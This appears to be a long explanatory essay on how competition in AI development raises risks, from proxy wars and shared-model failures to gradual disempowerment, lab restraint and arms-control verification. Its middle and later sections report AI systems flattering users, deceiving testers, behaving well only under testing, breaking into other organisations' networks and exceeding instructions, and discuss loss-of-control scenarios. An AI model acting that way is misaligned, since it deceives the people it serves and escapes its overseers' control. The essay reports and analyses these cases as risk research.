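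In past proxy wars, great powers had hours to decide and could deny involvement. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, for example, and both governments found it convenient to keep quiet. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could change this. Denial is harder if an ally's drones depend on its patron's software and data, and shorter decision times give the patron less chance to restrain the ally. The paper lists the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan as current dangers. Six outside states are involved in Sudan, where Russian and American naval forces operate near each other.

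Smaller wars can also make a later crisis between great powers more likely, even if they don't escalate. Fake videos and other disinformation make governments less willing to believe each other, and states that change patrons upset the balance between great powers. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Wars also let great powers see which military AI works, and that gives their rivals a reason to copy it. According to the paper, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge.

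The historical record is less clear. Kempkey and colleagues find that no Cold War proxy conflict became a great-power war, and they attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, rather than to low risk. Their finding depends on how they classify China, whose troops fought American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Counting Korea as a great-power war would strengthen their case that smaller wars draw in great powers, but it would also show that such a war can stay within one country. They judge only whether AI would raise the risk, not by how much, and they accept that better tools for verification and crisis management could limit the effect.

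### How AI could give leaders more time

People misread crises even without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed that a fighter was descending towards them. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. A system that pointed out the contradiction in plain words might have saved the airliner.

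Faster analysis can also leave more time for the decision. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If detection and analysis take 12 minutes and communications take 8, the president has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the 12 minutes to 4, the president has 18. This helps only if leaders spend the extra time thinking. In the Iran war, American commanders used faster targeting to hit more targets, not to spend longer on each. A rival could also cancel the gain with a missile that arrives in 22 minutes.

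Speeding up communication between rivals is safer than speeding up decisions to launch weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. AI translation could shorten such delays further, and a mistranslation would be easier to correct than a missile launch.

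Payne's games give some support to Sarah Kreps's hope that advanced AI could predict how a rival will react, but only when there was no deadline. In those games, Claude's predictions of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on the scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, the models sometimes failed when a forecast mattered most. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint immediately before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. In one of them, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat.

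AI may be more useful for checking facts than for predicting leaders. In the earlier example, an armed force with one hour to check each of 10 false alarms acted on almost nine of them. If AI helped its staff find half of the remaining errors every ten minutes instead of every six hours, only one in 64 would remain undetected after an hour, and the force would act on a false alarm about once in six years. In the case of the Chinese ship, such a tool could have compared the report's claim with the original intelligence before the report went out. To avoid approving the same error, it would need to work from the original documents and make different mistakes from the chatbot that wrote the report.

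## Accidents, loss of control and loss of human influence

A fact-checking tool is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot it checks. An economy can also be vulnerable to shared mistakes if most of its hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a few AI models, and those mistakes could do great damage even without a war.

Hurried deployment can cause three kinds of large-scale harm in peacetime. In an accident, a system malfunctions, but people can still repair it or switch it off. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, and people can no longer stop them. In a loss of human influence, the systems may do what their owners ask, but companies and governments depend less on most people and so have less reason to serve them.

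### Why shared models fail together

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI systems to set drug doses, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and the other hospitals can take its patients. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 hospitals use the same model, and every fault affects every copy, they all fail together about once in 100 days. The average is still one failure a day, but when the systems fail, no other hospital can take the patients.

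If 100 hospitals were split evenly among four unrelated AI models, most failures would affect at most 25 of them. But if the best model fails on 1% of days and the next best on 1.5%, each hospital has a reason to choose the best, and competition for patients adds to the pressure. Sharing a model also helps attackers, because an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI systems to remain varied, partly because variety makes a population more resilient. Farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. A farmer can ensure this variety because he owns the whole field, but no hospital can ensure it across AI systems, since each chooses only for itself. Competition can also reduce variety, as Hendrycks's own example of web browsers shows. Google's Chrome was so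 successful that Microsoft built Edge on the same underlying technology, so a flaw in the shared code can affect users of either browser.

Ordinary software has already caused widespread disruption when it was released quickly and with too little testing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike issues such updates quickly because new attacks appear quickly, and it had not tested this one on a small group of customers first.

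### What shorter testing misses

Rare faults take many trials to find. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses and testers can try 1,000 cases a day. The chance that they miss it is 5% after 30 days of testing, but 74% after only three. If the model then handles 10 million requests a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times on the first day.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

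Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so one mistake could affect many of them at once. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it had no specific test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. Three days later it began to withdraw the update.

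OpenAI's account describes poor judgement more than haste, and does not blame competition. But a company competing for users has a strong reason to put their approval ahead of its testers' doubts. OpenAI could reverse this mistake within days, though some mistakes, such as a wrong dose given in a hospital, cannot be reversed.

### Deploying a system whose goals nobody can verify

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, but they cannot reliably tell what its goals are. A model that is always honest and one that is honest only during tests can give the same answers to every test question. Hendrycks adds that people reward answers they believe are right, so training can teach a model to agree with people even when they are wrong.

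Suppose 20 of 100 new systems have goals that would make them dangerous if they gained enough power. A test catches 16 of them and passes all the safe systems. Of the 84 that pass, 4 (about 5%) are dangerous. If most of the dangerous systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 4. Then 16 of the 96 that pass (about 17%) are dangerous.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had entered other organisations' networks without permission, according to The National's *AI model escapes and hacks another company during testing* (2026) and Moyo's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (2026). Such behaviour shows that developers cannot always predict what their systems will do, although it does not prove that a model has hidden goals.

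A developer without rivals might spend another year trying to reduce a 5% risk that its system will escape control. Suppose instead that nine rivals are deploying systems that each carry an independent 5% risk. The chance that at least one escapes is already 37%, and a tenth system raises it only to 40%. By waiting, the developer would give up its place in the market to reduce the overall risk by three percentage points. If all ten systems shared the same flaw, waiting would achieve even less. This reasoning is weaker for a leading developer whose caution others might copy.

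Rivals may also choose systems that perform better but are harder to understand. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind built twenty years later, learned by playing against itself. It became much stronger and could master other games, but nobody could read its strategy from a list of rules. Hendrycks sees this change as an example of competition eroding safety. Competition is only part of the explanation, because researchers without rivals would also have wanted the stronger program. Developers can still decide that a system isn't safe enough, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in September 2026.

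### Natural selection among AI systems

The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues briefly argued that natural selection will favour AI systems with harmful traits. Hendrycks's own paper gives the full argument, using the three conditions for natural selection described earlier, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. It points out that AI systems can pass on their traits without reproducing, since developers reuse successful designs and training data.

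Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends this. For example, a system that has become part of everything a company does is harder to remove than one that does a single small job, so it is more likely to survive and serve as the basis for later systems. If it also manages the company's money and staff, people have less control over what replaces it.

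Even a small advantage can let unscrupulous AI systems outnumber scrupulous ones. Suppose 10% of the AI systems in use are unscrupulous and multiply 10% faster in each generation than the rest. They become the majority after 24 generations, which takes six years if developers release four generations a year. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take 600 years.

Lewontin's conditions make selection likely but do not determine which traits it favours. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that competition continues, that unscrupulous systems do better in it, and that people cannot reverse that advantage. If unscrupulous systems would otherwise multiply 10% faster than the others, but fines and lost customers cut their rate by a tenth, they would multiply 1% more slowly (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and their share would shrink. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented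 scale could prevent the competition that drives natural selection.

People have also controlled selection before, as when farmers made cattle docile by choosing which animals to breed. But a farmer can see that a bull is aggressive, while a company may not notice that its AI is deceiving it. Hendrycks points out that a system can sell well by only appearing useful. So the argument is much stronger for faults that buyers cannot detect.

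### Rewards for the least scrupulous

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar argument about the companies and states that use AI. They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If dangerous technologies also bring growth, the countries most willing to neglect safety will grow faster and gain power, even if no country changes its policy. More conscientious countries may then lower their standards to keep up. Environmental protections and other ethical limits could come under the same pressure.

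Rapid growth makes a cautious economy fall further behind. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2.4% because it is more careful. After ten years, the first is 6% larger. If AI raises the rates to 50% and 40% instead, the first is almost twice as large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about blackmail. A government that values its citizens' lives cannot credibly threaten to release an engineered disease that would kill many of them, but a group that does not care about its own members can. New weapons could therefore give more power to people who are indifferent to human life.

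Competition can also reward good behaviour. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that buyers in an open market will prefer honest, reliable models, which would favour those traits among AI systems even if reckless states were gaining power. A state whose carelessness caused a disaster at home might lose its lead. AI could also help rivals cooperate. Two AI negotiators could exchange secrets, report only the final agreement, and forget the rest. That would remove one obstacle to a deal, though each side would first have to trust the other's negotiator.

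### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and later that year in a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
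2. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers.
3. As AI gets better and cheaper at this work, an organisation that relies on people falls behind its competitors, so it replaces them.
4. Strikes, resignations and refusals to obey then have less effect, and institutions have less reason to consider what people want.
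5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to change laws, for example, while news and entertainment made by AI may persuade people to accept the change.
6. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, even if nearly everyone wants to.

Some invented tax figures illustrate the fourth step. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages and $40 billion is profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects $26 billion, 69% of it from wages. AI then doubles the country's income to $200 billion, but wages fall to $20 billion. At the same tax rates, the government now collects $42 billion, only 14% of it from wages. It can afford to support everyone who has lost a job, but its revenue depends far less on people's work.

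Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. One explanation is that rulers who can live off oil do not need to tax their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may survive even when a government needs its taxpayers less, although Norway has continued to need workers and soldiers.

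The third step has hardly begun. In the American survey described earlier, almost 96% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment over six months. The argument is therefore a forecast about much more capable AI, which current data cannot confirm or rule out.

### Owners, voters and AI advisers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people will still own companies even if they no longer work for them. He argues that profits would go to these owners, whose AI systems could invest the money for them, and that governments could heavily tax any wages AI systems earned. He also sees no reason why competition would force people to give up ownership, since a company can let AI make every decision and still pay its shareholders.

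This helps only people who own something, and property depends on a state that protects it. A worker who loses their savings today can earn more, but in a world without jobs, someone who lives entirely on investments could not. Ownership also does not always bring control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he does not decide how to spend them. But English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual, unnoticed loss.

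People could also vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. This would work best early, while governments still needed people, because a government with machines to enforce its orders might later ignore an election. In August 1991 Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army loyal to one leader would not refuse. People could reduce this danger by preventing anyone from gaining sole control of such an army.

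A third defence is to give everyone an AI adviser that acts for them. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and company heads with truthful advisers could lose their power by mistake, because the advisers would warn them and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement. But a warning does not remove the incentives. As in the layoff trap, each actor may know that everyone would do better if all held back, yet still gain by going ahead. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, though leaders may disagree about how to divide its benefits. Some people may also prefer an adviser that flatters them, as users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to.

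Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better knowledge and more capable AI than people have now. But people may have less power to respond by the time the problem is obvious. A union whose members do all of a port's work can shut the port down, but not once machines have replaced 90% of them.

He also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. If AI shared people's goals and made better decisions, refusing its help could be a serious mistake. To hand over decisions safely, people would need a way to verify the AI's goals, and the difficulty of doing that is also what makes loss of control possible.

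If developers solve that problem, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power. The difference might not matter much to people outside that small group. He accepts that market competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone planning a coup. When he tried to make the strongest case that all humans could lose power, imagining about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

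### Where 272 experts ranked competition

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, allows a rough comparison of these dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers. Participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with and without pragmatic safeguards.

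These are the five risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competition ranked fourth of these five in the chance of catastrophe. It also missed the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Competition may have ranked low because it usually does harm by making other dangers worse. An expert who feared that a race would lead to an engineered pandemic could have chosen weapons instead.

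The experts thought safeguards would more than halve the risk from competition but reduce the risk from concentrated power less. The risk from AI whose goals conflict with people's was between the two, at 9% with safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. The percentages cannot be added, because the same catastrophe could count under several risks.

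The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues fear that competition could weaken both groups, because developers that fall behind by being careful may also press governments for looser rules.

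## What can hold the pressure back

In 2026 two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed work for safety and stayed in business, so the unqualified claim that no actor can survive holding back is false. It is harder to determine how much restraint an actor can survive while its rivals carry on.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer AI development, and to hold it back when safety requires that. The incentives that restraint changes depend on who takes part:

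| Who holds back | Which incentive changes | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One company or armed force alone | Its rivals' incentives stay the same. It holds back because an unsafe system would hurt it more than a delay. | Rivals overtake it. |
| Companies, by agreement | Each has less to fear from the others in the agreement. | Members cheat, or outsiders catch up. |
| One country, by law | Penalties make rushing less profitable for every company there. | Foreign rivals catch up, or companies get the law weakened. |
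| States, by agreement | Each has less reason to fear what the others are building. | Cheating is hard to detect, and no court can punish it. |

Suppose company A has the best model, company B is 2 months behind, company C is 6 months behind, and a Chinese company is 9 months behind. If A stops alone, B catches up in 2 months. If A and B stop together, C catches up with A in 6 months. But C passes B after 4 months, and B may want to leave the agreement then. If an American law stops all three, the Chinese company takes 9 months to catch up with A. Only an agreement that includes China removes the deadline. The example assumes that followers keep their pace, but those who copy the leader's models would slow down if the leader stopped releasing new ones.

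### What restraint cost OpenAI

In July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had compromised its research systems and broken into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded with a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Closer monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" to its research.

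On 7 August OpenAI decided that its new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and moved it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%. The rule achieved its purpose, because OpenAI wanted to secure Astra, not to do less research. But a limit meant to slow a company down would have to cover all its models.

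OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the newer model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model deceived people too often and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Jain also said that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers pay for persistence, which is closely related to the fault that stopped the release.

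When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an expected major improvement at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the visible setback was a delay of about a month. A company with no other good model on sale would have faced a much harder choice. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want an agent that lies to them.

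### Whether one company should stop alone

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the start of training for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap between how long Anthropic will wait alone and how long it thinks everyone should wait is a rough measure of competitive pressure, though the company may also have practical reasons to try a short wait first.

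Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed it, and some buyers may have expected new rules to favour established companies.

Some AI safety researchers want a leading company to go further and stop. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against stopping alone with no plan for what happens if the race continues, because a careful company that did this would waste its lead. If a global pause proves impossible, Alexander would prefer the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on alignment research, with help from almost superintelligent AI. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan if the race cannot be stopped.

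In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a company could make its pause conditional. It would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if no other company followed. In a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, such a pause could build that trust. In a prisoner's dilemma the pause would fail, but the company would lose only the months it had waited. Irving concedes that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence about whether rivals are following.

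Conditions in a safety policy can also loosen restraint. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless developer can lead a careful one to lower its standards, as in the race models. OpenAI did promise to confirm that the risks had really changed before adjusting its requirements.

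### A shared limit and its yardstick

Many people who build AI want someone to slow the race. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

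On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

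Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so a lower number means better prediction.

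Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses what models gain from reasoning step by step (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. On 4 December Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

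Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it much better at predicting text. The limit could therefore encourage the training that most worries OpenAI, the company proposing it. OpenAI counted its large reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work even before the July break-in.

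Antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so the companies may need a government's permission to slow down together. Governments have good reason to be wary, because an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out the proposal, itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

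### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on its risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

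Waiting before using each new model slows a company's progress without stopping it. Suppose a company gains 2 levels of capability a month with its newest model's help and 1 with only an older model's, and gets a much stronger model every six months. If it waits three months before using each new model, it gains 18 levels a year instead of 24. A rival with the same monthly rates that never waits would gain 6 levels on it each year.

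*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Fixed costs make this a real danger. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million pays 20%. Rules that apply only at the frontier spare small companies at first, but burden them once they become serious competitors.

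The waiting period, by contrast, most burdens the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule can also benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce risk, as aircraft safety standards do. Sacks's charge is a good reason for officials to choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from people outside the companies.

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready. Auditors can make it harder for a company to hide that it is cutting corners.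 But because the commitments are voluntary, a company that broke them would not be fined, though it would risk its reputation and the president's goodwill.

### What China would do

Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Amodei partly shares this worry and wrote in September that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. This objection is stronger the more of its lead the United States would use up. In the calculation above, a lead of 12 levels would last two years even against a Chinese developer that worked as fast as the Americans and never waited. China's shortage of chips makes that pace unlikely, but theft and distillation could bring China closer to it.

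China might also slow down if the United States did. A limit on training the strongest models would interfere less with its AI Plus plan for the economy than a limit on deployment would. But a limit agreed while the United States was ahead could lock in the American lead, and Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that was the purpose. They might accept a limit on the most dangerous models more readily if the United States relaxed its chip restrictions. Each government would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

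### What inspectors can count

Limits on training are the easiest to check, because training a frontier model takes many chips, and large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. Suppose training takes 100,000 chips for 90 days. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need almost 25 years to do the same work. But if a copy of a finished model can run on 8 chips, that site can run 125 copies at once, perhaps to plan attacks or search for flaws in a rival's software.

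Inspectors also need to know what the visible chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of each run to confirm that it produced those fingerprints. If a cheat used 1% of a country's known chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample would miss smuggled chips, so an agreement would also need records of who bought each chip.

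Such a limit would weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and would end up inspecting many ordinary businesses.

Checking how an armed force uses a finished model is much harder. Inspectors could board the southern navy's ships and watch an officer confirm every radar label, but the navy could remove that step the next day with a software update that leaves the ships looking the same. The south also wouldn't let northern inspectors read its code, since they might learn how to fool the system. The four premises mainly concern deployment, which is the harder part to verify.

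### Secret laboratories and visible missile silos

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Satellites were of little help because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

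Mistrust helped keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States had given up its own weapons. But President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was any treaty. The United States did not restart it even when it suspected the Soviets of cheating, mainly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A state can hold back without verification if it expects to lose little when its rival cheats. Few admirals would expect to lose little if only their rival used superhuman AI to recognise missiles.

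Arms control worked better where each side could count what the other had. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Both had satellites that could see silos, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own launchers. In 1983 American satellites found a giant radar that the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk in violation of a related treaty on missile defence. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

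But satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides put several on each missile and added thousands over the next decade. A limit on perplexity could similarly lead developers to improve whatever it left out.

A 1987 treaty allowed closer inspection. The two states agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, and let each other's inspectors monitor a missile factory around the clock. A complete ban was easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single forbidden missile proved a violation. AI has too many peaceful uses for a complete ban, except perhaps on the largest training runs. Political support for such treaties can also disappear. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it,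 and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Many favour banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander cannot control, and regulating the rest, for example by restricting their targets or how long they may operate. The negotiators had until the end of 2026 to finish. The talks have not yet produced a binding agreement, and any participating state can block one because decisions require consensus.

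Most states would like to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks in New York. In November 2025 one of its committees passed another resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. The majority could write a treaty without them, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That ban greatly reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left it because they fear Russia, which suggests that a threatened state can easily decide restraint is too dangerous.

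Weaker promises have not attracted the two leading AI powers either. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not.

### Contacts between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Six months later the two countries' presidents promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan.

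Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Burnham has so far described principles, which governments can sign without changing much. Disclosure could still help if it corrected false beliefs about what rivals were doing, and it would be less dangerous than trying to deter them with threats of sabotage.

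States can also agree on rules for behaviour that each side can observe for itself. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and neither navy had to reveal how its weapons worked. In 2014 the United States, China and 19 other countries approved a voluntary code for unplanned meetings at sea, which advises commanders not to point fire-control radar at other ships. In the strait, the shooting began when the southern ship's guidance radar came on. The north could not have inspected the software that switched the radar on, but it could have detected every violation of a rule against using it.
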